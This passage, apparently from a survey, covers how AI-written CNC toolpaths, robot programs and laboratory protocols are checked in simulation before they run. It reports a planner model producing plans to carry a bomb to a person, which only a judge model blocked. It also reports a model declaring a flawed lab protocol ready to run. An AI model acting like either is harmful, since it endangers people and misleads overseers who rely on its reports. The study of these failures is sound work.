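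Reading the lights from a picture seems unnecessary. The controller must have all three values to display them, so software connected to it could apply the same rules to them directly. A camera and a vision model might be more useful for detecting things the controller can't, such as a clamp that someone forgot to remove.

### Leaving the toolpaths to CAM software

A newer approach leaves the coordinates to other software. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system in which the language model chooses the operations, tools, speeds and depths of cut. FreeCAD, a free design and CAM package, and the team's own software then calculate the toolpaths and write the G-code.

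A simulator compares the resulting shape with the design. The software corrects some errors itself, for example by adding another pass where metal remains. It reports the others to the model, with the feature and operation where each occurred. The model can respond only with changes from a fixed list, such as using a different tool or dropping an operation. The system builds the program up to three times and keeps the best version.

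For one part, the first program cut too deep over 7.5 percent of the surface. The model then removed the deburring operation, which is meant to clean up sharp edges. The second program did not cut too deep anywhere and left 99.9 percent of the surface within tolerance.

The team tested MillBill on 100 parts from a public library, 90 of which need cutting from more than one side. The score is the share of the designed surface that is within 0.1 mm of its correct position in the simulation. For comparison, the team had three language models write their own geometry software and G-code for the same parts. Two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were leading models of 2026. The third, Qwen3.8-27B, is the much smaller open model that MillBill uses.

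| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |

(The GPT-6 Astra average covers 99 parts and the Qwen average 82, because the other programs could not be scored.)

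On its own, the language model Qwen scored less than the 10.6 percent it would have received for leaving the stock uncut. Inside the MillBill software, it could do little harm but also contributed little. MillBill's defaults, which follow standard shop practice, scored 97.0 percent without the model. Adding the model improved 43 parts and made 23 worse.

The feedback helped more, raising the average score of MillBill's programs from 95.6 percent on the first build to 97.2 on the second and 97.4 on the third.

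GPT-6 Astra's result shows that language models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5 failed to machine a cube with five holes. It had a budget of two dollars per part and no feedback from the simulator, so the comparison probably understates how well it could do if it could use that feedback to revise its programs. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, it scored 90.2 percent, slightly ahead of MillBill's 89.3 percent. The models that wrote their own code made most of their errors when converting coordinates for cuts from the side of the part and when applying tool offsets. Some also added deburring passes that cut into the part.

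The scores are averages over surface area, so they don't show how many parts would pass inspection. A hole in the wrong place may take up less than 1 percent of the surface and still make a part useless. MillBill uses the same simulator to choose its best program and to calculate the final score, so an error in the simulator would go unnoticed in both.

That simulator does not model clamps. It treats every rapid move as a straight line and does not check for tool-holder collisions or moves beyond the machine's travel limits. Six of the 100 parts are too long for a typical machine of this type. The team did not cut any of the parts, so the test shows that the programs produce nearly the right shape but does not show that they are safe to run.

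### Proving that the tool never enters a clamp's space

*Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, 2026) proposes replacing some of this simulation with a mathematical proof. Separation logic is a method for proving that different parts of a computer program don't interfere with each other's memory. Lee divides the machine's workspace into small cells, treats each cell as a memory address, and labels it Tool, Environment (which includes the clamps), Stock or Empty.

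The central operation is the separating conjunction, written P * Q. It is true only if the cells can be divided into two groups that share no cell, with P true of one group and Q true of the other. If the tool needs a cell that belongs to a clamp, no such division exists and the proof fails.

Before the proof, other software converts each move into a list of cells. For a `G01` cutting move, it lists the cells along the straight line between the end points. For a `G00` rapid move, it lists every cell in the box with those points at opposite corners, because the controller might follow any route inside it.

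Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, then calculates the cells that the tool needs as

V = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin.

The symbol ⊕ means adding every position in one set to every position in the other. In effect, the software enlarges the tool by the margin and places it at every point on the path.

A rapid move passes only if all the cells in V are Empty, apart from those the tool already occupies. A cutting move may also enter Stock, but neither type of move may enter Environment. After each move, the cells the tool passed through become Empty.

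Lee gives an example with a single row of cells numbered 0 to 10. The tool starts at 0, the stock fills cells 4 to 6, and a clamp fills cells 8 and 9. A rapid move to 3 passes the check, and so does a cutting move from 3 to 6, which removes the stock. A rapid move from 6 to 9 requires cells 8 and 9 to be empty, but the clamp is there, so the proof fails.

The box rule deals with the bent rapid moves that many simulators get wrong. In the earlier example, `G00 X100 Y40` hit a clamp on a controller that moved both axes at equal speed, but cleared it on a controller that moved in a straight line. The box between the two points includes part of the clamp, so the proof rejects the move for every controller. Rejecting it is safe, but it is a false alarm for the straight-line controller, even though Lee describes the feedback as "zero-false-positive."

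When a proof fails, the software finds the smallest box that contains all the disputed cells and sends it to the language model. In the sample message, a cutting move to X50 Y50 Z-5 enters the environment between 45 and 55 in X and Y, and between -10 and 0 in Z. The message also includes the line number, an instruction to rewrite the lines around it, and a suggestion to raise the tool before moving sideways. This feedback is much more helpful than GLLM's single distance because it shows where the problem is.

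Neither paper reports a success rate or a machined part. The only demonstration on a real design file extracts the positions and sizes of surfaces from a standard test model. Lee writes that experimental validation is still under way, so the statement that the language model "rapidly converges on a safe solution" is a prediction.

The proof is also closer to simulation than it may sound. Every coordinate is a fixed number before the proof begins, so it only tests whether lists of cells overlap. A voxel simulator with the same cells, paths and margin would accept and reject the same moves. The logic may be more useful on machines with two tools, where it can require one tool to leave a shared area before the other enters.

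### What the proof would let through

None of the four labels stands for the finished part. Suppose the drawing calls for a pocket 10 mm deep in a block 50 mm thick, and the language model writes `Z-40` instead of `Z-10`. The tool enters only cells labeled Stock or Empty, so the proof succeeds even though the part is ruined. GLLM's path comparison wouldn't catch the mistake either, because it ignores depth.

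Lee extracts the shape of the designed part from the CAD file, but labeling it as Environment would not solve the problem. The enlarged tool would overlap the part during every finishing pass, so every finishing pass would fail the proof. The method needs a fifth label for the finished part, and it must check cells with that label using the tool's actual size.

The tool also has only one label. If its model includes the holder, a holder that runs into the block counts as cutting. If the model leaves the holder out, the proof can't detect a collision between the holder and a clamp. The rules cover only `G00` and `G01`, so they don't yet apply to programs with arcs.

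A more serious error is that the later paper uses the same enlarged set V both to look for collisions and to record which metal the tool has removed from the stock. With a tool radius of 5 mm and a margin of 2 mm, the real slot is 10 mm wide but the recorded slot is 14 mm wide. The method therefore labels 2 mm of solid metal on each side of the slot as Empty.

This does no harm with one straight slot. The method also enlarges the tool for later rapid moves, so it keeps the tool's center on the line that it has already followed. The trouble starts when two recorded slots meet. Suppose the program cuts two parallel slots whose center lines are 14 mm apart:

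| | First slot | Second slot | Metal left between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the machine | -5 to 5 mm | 9 to 19 mm | 4 mm |
| In the proof's record | -7 to 7 mm | 7 to 21 mm | None |

If the next line is a rapid move from the center of one slot to the center of the other at full depth, the enlarged tool needs the space from -7 to 21 mm. All of that space is recorded as Empty, so the move passes the proof. On the machine, the tool hits a solid, 4 mm thick wall at rapid speed.

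The step-by-step algorithm in Lee's other paper avoids this error because it leaves out the margin. It records the removed metal correctly, but it could approve a move that passes too close to a clamp.

The fix is to calculate two sets of cells, one with the enlarged tool to check for collisions and one with the actual tool to remove stock. The proof would then reject the move through the wall. It would also reject a harmless rapid move back along a single slot, because a tool enlarged to 14 mm doesn't fit in a 10 mm wide slot. The program would have to make that return with `G01`, which is allowed to pass through cells labeled Stock.

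## Robot programs tested in a model of the actual workspace

Simulating a robot's program requires a model of its workspace. A machine shop can base its model on drawings of the machine, vise and tools, and on offsets the operator measures. A robot arm on a workbench may have to pick up a mug that has no drawing, from wherever someone last put it down, so software has to build the model first, usually from camera images.

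### Building the model from camera images

*CoEnv* (2026) describes software that builds a digital twin of a bench shared by two or three robot arms. Two or three fixed cameras record the color and distance of each point in view.

An image-recognition model first finds the objects and marks which pixels belong to each. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accepts images, uses the surroundings to tell apart objects that look alike, such as two cubes. The software looks for the objects the task involves, so it may leave out a cup forgotten at the back of the bench.

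CoEnv then generates a solid shape for each object from a few reference pictures and scales it to the object's real dimensions. For collision tests, the simulator uses simpler convex shapes, which have no hollows. A single convex shape around a cooking pot would close the top, so a hollow object needs several convex pieces.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SIMPACT*, build their model from a single image with distances, so the software has to guess what the far side of each object looks like. It scales the guessed shape until its diagonal matches the diagonal of the part that the camera recorded. Suppose a box is 100 mm tall, 80 mm wide and 60 mm deep, but the camera records only the front 40 mm of its depth. The two diagonals are

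√(100² + 80² + 40²) ≈ 134 mm and √(100² + 80² + 60²) ≈ 141 mm,

so the software makes the whole box 5 percent too small. The model is 95 mm tall, and a gripper that clears it by 3 mm in the simulation hits the real box.

The software also has to find each object's pose (its position and orientation). CoEnv estimates the pose separately from each camera and averages the results. If one estimate puts a cube 4 mm too far left and the other 2 mm too far right, the average is off by 1 mm, but if both errors are to the left, the average is off by 3 mm.

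Errors in the same direction can arise when the cameras are not quite where the software assumes. If a camera points 0.2° away from its assumed direction, an object one meter away appears 3.5 mm out of place. To reduce this error, CoEnv draws the modeled scene as each camera should see it, compares the drawing with the real image, and adjusts the assumed camera position until the match stops improving.

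An error of a few millimeters usually remains. The Karlsruhe team's camera system for machine tools had similar accuracy, but on those machines a touch probe could make the final measurement. A robot that relies on cameras alone has to grasp the object despite that error.

Weight and friction don't show up in an image at all. CoEnv assigns them by type of object, and SIMPACT has a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) estimate them. How much a wrong estimate matters depends on the task. Suppose a robot slowly pushes a carton across a table. If w is the carton's depth in the direction of the push and μ is the coefficient of friction, the carton tips over when the robot pushes at a height greater than

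h = w/(2μ).

The weight cancels out, so an error in it doesn't change the limit, but an error in the friction coefficient μ does. A carton 60 mm deep tips if pushed above 100 mm when μ is 0.3, or above 60 mm when μ is 0.5. A push at 80 mm would therefore slide the carton in a simulation that uses 0.3 but knock it over on a real table where μ is 0.5.

### A coding agent that practices in the twin

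CoEx, the second half of the system in *CoEnv*, uses the twin to develop robot programs. GPT-5.6 Sol divides the task into steps and assigns each to an arm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then writes a complete Python program for all the arms. The program can read the exact position of every modeled object, and it controls the arms with four commands: move, rotate, grasp and release. It also saves images and positions at critical moments, such as just before a grasp.

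As with G-code, a program that fails in the simulator goes back for a rewrite. Claude Code looks for the cause in the logs and images. It has up to ten rounds, each starting from the same state.

Practicing on the real bench would be slow and could damage the arms. The arms also block the cameras' view of each other, whereas in the twin the agent can look from any angle. In a simpler version of the system, fixing the viewpoint lowered the success rate on the real robots from 50 to 30 percent. Without the checks at critical moments, the rate fell to 20 percent.

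The simpler version used the same twin but had GPT-5.6 Sol choose one command at a time instead of writing a whole program. The team tested both versions on real arms, with ten trials per task:

| Task | CoEx | One command at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 9 | 6 |
| Lift a ball with two arms | 6 | 4 |
| Hand a cylinder from one arm to another | 6 | 4 |
| Put cucumbers in a pot | 6 | 4 |
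| Sweep a box with a brush | 8 | 7 |
| Total successes | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The difference of 20 percentage points reflects the advantage of writing and testing a whole program, and perhaps also the change of language model. It does not measure simulation's contribution, because both versions did trial runs in the twin.

The one-command version completed the first stage of the task in 44 trials, compared with 40 for CoEx, but finished the whole task in only 25, compared with 35 for CoEx. According to the paper, this is because small errors build up over a long series of separate decisions. A program that has run from start to finish in the twin has already coordinated the later steps.

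Ten of CoEx's 15 failures happened before the end of the first stage. Position errors were a major cause. To lift the ball, two arms must press on it from opposite sides at the same moment, and errors of 2 to 3 mm per arm were enough to leave a gap. All four failures in that task happened at this first contact. In other trials, a cube slid off the one below because the arm had placed it off center, and cucumbers hit the rim of a pot about 12 cm wide.

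The handover failed for a different reason. The program has to assume where the first arm will hold the cylinder, and it can't adjust if the arm ends up somewhere else. The agent also sometimes used up its ten rounds on tiny changes, such as moving a target by 1 mm, when the whole approach was wrong.

The paper doesn't break down the failures by cause, so it is unclear how many of the 15 programs worked in the twin but failed on the bench, and how many never worked in the twin.

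### The collision test before each move

Before a real arm moves, CoEnv performs one more check. The twin has recorded the angles of the arm's joints at the end of each command. The software fills in the motion between two such positions with

q(α) = (1 − α) q₁ + α q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two sets of joint angles and α runs from 0 to 1. It then calculates the swept volume of each arm and allows the move only if no two of these volumes overlap. Otherwise it discards the move and plans again from the current position.

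The team deployed 100 trajectories without a collision between arms, though 100 runs is a small sample for a rare event.

This test checks only for collisions between the arms, so it would not stop an arm from hitting the table, the pot, a camera stand or a person. The swept volume comes from the shapes of the arm's links, so it apparently also leaves out a brush or lid held in the gripper.

The earlier simulation includes the pot, but the real arm may take a different route past it because only the joint angles at the end of each command carry over from the twin. Suppose the simulated gripper moves in a straight line, while the real arm makes the same move by turning 60° about its base with the gripper 500 mm away from it. The real gripper then follows an arc that bulges 67 mm away from the straight line. A CNC machine can hit a clamp in the same way when its rapid moves deviate from a straight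 line. Running the full simulation again with the filled-in motion would catch the problem.

After the test, the arms replay the fixed trajectory without checking again where the objects are. If someone nudges a cube after the cameras have recorded it, the gripper closes where the cube used to be. A CNC machine also follows a fixed path, but its workpiece is clamped in place. The team ran all its experiments with a person watching, barriers around the workspace and emergency stops.

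### How often a simulated success was a real one

In SIMPACT, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes ten sequences of robot actions. A physics engine, which calculates motion and contact from the laws of mechanics, simulates each one. The model uses the results to write an improved sequence, with up to three revisions.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a real arm with seven tasks, such as stacking bowls, shaping a rope and sweeping coffee beans into a box. The average success rate was 71 percent, compared with 14 percent when the same model chose and revised its actions without seeing any simulations. This comparison is more direct evidence for the value of simulation than the one in CoEx, although each task had only ten trials per version.

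The team also ran 100 action sequences both in the simulation and on the robot. Half were final sequences from the full system, and half were first proposals, included to get more failures. The two results agreed in 89 cases. The other 11 were all false passes, meaning that the sequence succeeded in simulation but failed at the task on the robot, though it didn't necessarily break anything.

Someone deciding whether to run a program needs to know what share of the sequences that passed the simulation later failed. The final sequences succeeded on the robot 35 times out of 50, and with no false alarms, all 35 must have passed the simulation. Adding the 11 false passes means at least 46 sequences passed. The share of passes that failed was therefore between 11 percent (if all 100 passed) and 24 percent (if only 46 did).

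Seven of the 11 false passes came from two tasks that depend heavily on contact: tilting a box upright against another box, and squeezing modeling dough into a square. Better estimates of friction and stiffness might prevent some of these errors, but they aren't needed to find collisions between rigid objects.

### Checking the order of the steps

A robot's plan can fail for reasons unrelated to its exact motions. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) simulates plans made of steps such as "open the fridge" and "pick up the mug".

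PerceptTwin starts with a map that other software has built from a robot's camera images. The map contains a description and a cloud of measured points for each object. PerceptTwin finds a similar 3D model in a database or generates a new one, then fits it to the points. For a scene with about 30 objects, the database search took about five minutes and generation took about an hour. The generated shapes usually matched better, and in one scene the database search replaced a van with a pickup truck.

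A language model then decides which actions apply to each object, and fixed rules limit when the robot may perform them. The robot must be near an object and have a free hand to pick it up. It must be holding a knife to slice a vegetable, and it must open a container before putting something in it. If a one-armed robot picks up a mug and then tries to open the fridge, the simulation stops because its hand is full, and the planner receives an error message.

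A plan can obey all these rules and still do the wrong thing, so a second language model compares the state of the simulated scene before and after the plan. It labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. In one run it rejected a plan that left a bell pepper on top of a cooler instead of inside it. In another it flagged the robot's use of a knife within about 0.75 meters of a person.

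Gauthier and colleagues tested three OpenAI models as planners on five tasks that involved stacking blocks or preparing vegetables. Each planner attempted each task five times, with up to five rounds of feedback.

| Planner | First plan succeeds | Succeeds after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

The average gain was about 39 percentage points. The strongest model gained the most, so the feedback didn't make up for a weak planner.

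In a separate test, the user asked the robot to carry a bomb to a laptop and activate it, supposedly to reenact a scene from a movie. A person was standing next to the laptop. The planner produced plans to do this, and the judge reliably rejected them. It could do so because the map labeled the object as a bomb. If the mapping software had labeled it as a toy, the judge would have had no basis for rejecting the plans.

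All these successes took place in simulation. Real robots and cameras supplied some of the scans, but the paper doesn't report a physical robot carrying out any of the plans. The simulation also represents some actions only as text. Slicing an onion, for example, changes the onion's description, but no blade moves through it. PerceptTwin therefore checks whether a plan's steps are in a workable order, and the robot's motions still need a separate check.

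The team also asked 93 participants to watch videos of either the scanned points or the simulated plan and predict whether each plan would succeed. For plans that broke a rule, the simulation improved accuracy by up to 18 percent. This is unsurprising, because the simulation could display the error message for a problem the software had already found. When every step ran and participants only had to judge whether the final result was right, the improvement was not statistically significant.

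### Simulators for robots that act on images

How realistic the twin looks matters little for CoEx programs, which depend on the positions of objects, but a great deal for a learned policy, which takes camera images as input. For example, in a *CoEnv* experiment, a policy trained on 20 human demonstrations swept the box in 2 of 10 trials. Adding 200 recordings of a CoEx program running in the twin reduced this to 0 of 10. A policy trained on 200 recordings of the same program running on the real robot succeeded in 7 of 10.

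One solution combines a physics engine with realistic images. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a video of the workspace that takes two to five minutes to film. The software represents the scene as a large collection of small colored disks, which together look like the real scene from any angle. It also extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine, and a printed pattern on the bench provides the scale. Building the scene typically takes less than 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

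Simulated results match those from real robots more closely if the policy first gets some extra training on simulated images, but the real robot then has to run the retrained policy too.

A **video model** is a neural network that receives a camera image and the robot's next command and generates the image that should follow. The policy responds to the generated image with another command, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to supply shapes or friction, because the network has learned from recordings how scenes usually change. But it doesn't represent objects as solid bodies, so it has no list of positions or contacts for software to inspect. A person or another AI model has to watch the generated video to judge whether the task succeeded. CoEnv uses a physics engine instead because a coding agent needs to know exactly what went wrong.

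### Agreement between predicted and real success rates

Most studies of these simulators run several policies both in the simulator and on real robots, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), the results are useful for ranking policies even though the predicted and real success rates do not always match.

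Suppose three policies succeed 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time on a real robot, and the simulator predicts 60, 70 and 80 percent. The correlation is 1 because the points lie on a straight line, but the prediction for the worst policy is 40 percentage points too high. These predictions would be enough to choose the best of the three policies, but they could seriously mislead someone deciding whether the worst was good enough to use.

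Both kinds of simulator can achieve high correlations. Jain and colleagues report an average of 0.9 for their physics-based scenes, and 0.98 against RoboArena, a ranking based on tests with real robots. They found that the openly available video models of 2025 struggled with physical interaction. Newer ones do better. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a video model that closely reproduced RoboArena's ranking of eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies. That test was easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policies never had to respond to generated images.

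A high correlation for one group of policies may not hold for another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

Studies that measure the gap between predicted and real success rates are less encouraging. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares five video models on opening and closing drawers, using four versions of the same policy. The best model's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 15.1 percentage points, and the other four models' by 20.6 to 42.1.

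Checking a single program before it runs differs from ranking policies because errors don't average out over many trials. *WorldLine* (2026) tests whether video models can predict the success or failure of individual action sequences. The best model was right 74 percent of the time, and the next best were right 71 to 73 percent of the time. The physics simulations in SIMPACT were right 89 percent of the time, but on different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable.

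### Video models that predict success too often

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how policies fail inside seven video models. Most tests used a physics simulator as the reference instead of a real robot, so the team could repeat each run and change one detail at a time. Success rates in the best video model had a correlation of 0.597 with those in the simulator. Two sets of results from the simulator itself had a correlation of 0.942, so chance explains little of the difference between the video model and the simulator.

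In one test, when the team turned a bottle 80° from its original direction instead of 60°, the policy's success rate in the reference simulator fell from 100 percent to zero. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes and all seven models, 95 percent of the predictions understated the effect.

The team also compared six of the models with a real humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes. The models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average.

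One probable cause is the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for the resulting "optimism bias" by changing commands that normally succeed, for example making the gripper close too weakly or release too early. The six models that take robot commands directly showed a failure in only 13 to 49 percent of these cases. More training on successful demonstrations raised one model's score for completing normal tasks from 14 to 92 percent but cut the share of failures the model showed correctly from 49 to 23 percent. A larger version of the original model showed only 13 percent of the failures correctly.

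A simulator with this bias is poorly suited to checking programs because it is most likely to be wrong about the ones the check should reject.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful sequences, ran the altered versions to see which ones failed, and trained video models on the results. In tests with a cup and a physical arm, a model trained only on successes made 90 percent of the failed sequences look like successes. After training on failures as well, this fell to 33 percent.

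But a model can also avoid false passes by predicting failure almost every time. On one of Xu and colleagues' simulated test sets, the retrained model approved only 2.5 percent of the failed sequences but rejected 99.4 percent of the successful ones. On another, training on failures reduced false passes from 80 to 30 percent and raised false alarms from 31 to 38 percent. Reporting only the drop in false passes would exaggerate the improvement.

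*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model toward bad outcomes, and it sometimes predicts failure for a sequence that succeeded when a robot performed it. The paper argues that this is not always a false alarm, because the robot may have been lucky. Repeating the sequence with the object a few millimeters to one side could show whether it was.

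## Virtual runs of AI-written laboratory protocols

An automated laboratory is easier to model than the workbenches that CoEnv and SIMPACT reconstruct from camera images. The equipment stays in place, its dimensions are known, and the whole protocol often exists as a program before anything moves. The central machine is often a liquid handler, which moves pipettes over a deck with fixed positions for containers. Most samples sit in plastic plates of a standard size, with 96 wells in a grid. A robot arm carries the plates to other instruments, such as a plate reader, which measures the light from each well.

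A virtual run of a laboratory protocol resembles a toolpath check in a machine shop. The main difference is that a mill changes the shape of a solid block, which a geometric model can show, while a liquid handler leaves every plate the same shape, so the simulation has to track the contents of the wells.

### What a virtual run tracks

A virtual run checks a laboratory protocol by simulating it. The software starts with a description of the laboratory and goes through the commands in order. It tests whether each command is possible at that point before updating the description to reflect it.

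| What the software tracks | A command that fails the check |
|---|---|
| Positions | Picking up a plate from an empty position |
| Lids and doors | Pipetting into a plate that has its lid on |
| Volumes | Drawing 100 microliters from a well that holds 60 |
| Pipette tips | Taking a new tip from an empty rack |
| Time | Using an instrument before its last job has finished |

Suppose the next command moves 100 microliters from well A1 to well A2. The software checks that the pipette has a tip, neither well has a lid, A1 holds at least 100 microliters, and A2 has room for them. If so, it subtracts 100 from A1's recorded volume and adds 100 to A2's, without simulating the physics of the transfer.

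Checking some conditions also requires geometry. A flat-bottomed well 6.4 mm across has a floor area of about 32 mm². A microliter is a cubic millimeter, so 100 microliters fill the well to a depth of 100/32 ≈ 3.1 mm. A tip 4 mm above the floor would draw in air even though the well contains enough liquid.

### Real laboratory software with simulated robots

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that checks protocols written by language models. A language model turns a plan in plain English into a list of robot commands. MADSci, the program that coordinates the real laboratory, reads the list and sends the commands to a 3D simulation. The system replaces only the modules that normally communicate with the devices, so MADSci handles the commands and any errors as it would in a real run. The simulation would not reveal an error in the original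 modules.

The simulation reports unexpected collisions, positions that a robot arm cannot reach and plates that are not where the protocol needs them. Any error stops the run. The model then receives an English description of the error and rewrites the protocol.

The main test was a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. The correct protocol has 18 commands. The liquid handler fills a plate, then the arm takes it in turn to a machine that seals it, a thermocycler that heats and cools it, a machine that peels off the seal, and a plate reader. The thermocycler and the reader must both open before the arm can insert the plate.

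Hsu and colleagues tested six models, all from 2025 and now several generations old. GPT-5 wrote a correct protocol on its first attempt. The other five (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) left out the commands that open the two devices, so the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed lid.

After one error message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the mistake in both places and passed on the second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected it only in the place named in the message, so they failed at the other device on the second run and passed on the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite introduced new errors before it also passed on the third run.

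The team then turned the simulation off to test whether a model could correct its own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder task whose flawed plan required two plates in the reader at once. The model's first protocol contained this conflict, left out the open commands and turned some plates the wrong way during transfers.

When asked to look for mistakes, the model found the conflict and moved the first plate to a temporary position. The plate then blocked the second plate's route, which the model corrected in another review. It then reported that the protocol was ready to run, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices and some plates still faced the wrong way. This was one trial with one model, and a newer model might have found every error. But the trial shows why a model's approval of its own protocol is weak evidence that the protocol will run.

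### Executable protocols that are not correct

The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite protocol that passed the simulation lacked the command to peel the seal off the plate. The simulation reported no error because an arm can put a sealed plate into the reader without hitting anything. However, the reader needs an unsealed plate to give correct results. A researcher noticed the omission, and the model added the step when told about it.

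A protocol is executable if the equipment can carry out every command in order, and correct if doing so also produces the intended experiment. The missing peel step resembles the pocket that ChatGPT deleted from a milling program, except that PRISM has nothing like the part's design to compare the result with. A researcher therefore reviews each protocol after it passes the virtual run.

PRISM's simulation contains no liquid, so the simulated arm would move a plate with the wrong volumes exactly as it moves a correct one. The review therefore also has to check the volumes. In a separate test, five of the models planned the PCR transfers from a general goal, and other AI agents criticized and corrected their plans. Four of the five still calculated the volumes incorrectly.

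A virtual run could check some of a protocol's results if the scientist listed the required ones in advance. For a PCR, the scientist might specify what each well must contain before heating and that the plate must be unsealed when it enters the reader. The software could then compare its records with the list, if it tracks liquids and seals.

Hsu and colleagues ran one PCR protocol on the real equipment. The wells containing the DNA to be copied gave a strong signal and the control wells did not, as in the same experiment done by hand.

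### Keeping the twin's state between runs

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system whose digital twin records the volume, depth and contents of every container, along with the tips, lids and positions on the deck. An AI agent writes the protocol in blocks, such as a series of dilutions. VERID copies the twin's current state and runs each block on the copy, skipping waiting times. If the block passes, VERID checks it again against the latest state immediately before sending it to the equipment.

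The twin keeps its state when a block ends, which prevents one kind of false pass. Suppose a trough holds 12 milliliters of a chemical and each of two runs needs 8. If the simulator resets the trough to full before each run, both runs pass, but on the real equipment the second run starts to draw air after 4 milliliters. A twin that keeps the trough's level from the first run rejects the second because only 4 milliliters remain.

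The stored state also helps after a fault. In one experiment, communication failed while the equipment was diluting the last of four dyes. The twin had recorded the finished steps, so the agent continued from that point without repeating the first three dyes.

But the records can be wrong, and then every later run starts with the error. If each of 100 transfers takes 2 microliters more than the command specifies, the twin overstates the remaining volume by 200 microliters. A machine shop has the same problem when someone changes a tool without updating the tool table.

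Checking the state immediately before a run does not protect the program from later changes, so Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 236 commands for a liquid handler and ran them in a simulator that matched the robot's software version. It then recorded the program's hash, and the software that controls access to the robot rejected any program with a different hash.

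### Eight tips in a short trough

In one of Google's experiments, the agent, which used a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon, tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough 71.2 mm long. VERID rejected the move because eight tips need at least 72.0 mm. The agent instead mixed the liquid with seven tips, which need 63.0 mm, then took samples with four at a time.

These figures allow 9 mm for each tip, which is also the usual distance between the centers of neighboring tips. With that spacing, the outermost centers of eight tips are 63 mm apart, so the tips would fit in the trough if each was less than 8.2 mm wide. The rejection may therefore have been a false alarm, but it did little harm because the agent found another way to do the job within the same turn.

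### Liquid that did not mix

VERID did not predict two errors that affected the measurements. One appeared in a serial dilution, in which the equipment moves half the liquid from each well into an equal volume of water in the next. If each well is fully mixed, the concentration halves at every step.

The plate reader showed that each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 for three dyes and 1.6 to 1.8 for the fourth, instead of 2. The error compounds with each step. Eleven correct steps reduce the concentration by a factor of 2¹¹ = 2,048, but eleven steps of 1.45 reduce it by a factor of about 60, so the last well would be 34 times too concentrated.

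The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator then saw what was going wrong in a video taken from the side of the transparent plate. The tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried forward 68 to 70 percent of the dye. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well, which partly blocked their openings and caused large differences between wells that should have matched.

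The agent raised the tips 1.5 mm and had them draw liquid from near the bottom and release it near the surface. The dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99, a large improvement, but at 1.92 the last of eleven wells would still be more than 50 percent too concentrated.

The virtual run could not have found the problem by tracking amounts alone. Moving half the liquid moves half the dye only if the liquid is well mixed, and the twin did not model how well a given pipetting motion mixes it.

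### Dye left on the tips

The other error appeared after the agent used seven of the eight tips to mix a trough. When it then delivered dye with all eight, the channel that had stayed dry during mixing appeared to deliver 28 to 47 percent less than the others, suggesting that it was faulty.

The agent designed a test to find out whether channel 8 was faulty. With eight dry tips, every channel delivered nearly the same amount, so it was not. When channels 1 to 7 first mixed the liquid in the trough, channel 8's reading was again about 28 percent lower than the rest. When the agent instead mixed with channels 2 to 8 and left channel 1 dry, channel 1's reading was about 29 percent low and channel 8's was normal.

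The low reading moved with the dry tip, so that tip had delivered the correct volume and the other seven had delivered too much. Mixing had coated the inner walls of those seven with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 4.9 microliters to the intended 12.

The same film explained an error in the dilutions. A 24-microliter dose should contain twice as much dye as a 12-microliter dose, but the actual ratio was

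(24 + 4.9)/(12 + 4.9) ≈ 1.71,

which is 14.5 percent too low. If all eight tips had mixed the trough, all eight would have delivered about 40 percent too much, and no channel would have looked unusual.

### Rules for doors, tips and controls

PRISM and VERID catch bookkeeping errors and commands that the equipment cannot carry out. They miss physical effects that their models leave out and steps that matter only because of the experiment's purpose. Written rules can cover some of these purposes and can also find many impossible commands with less effort than simulation.

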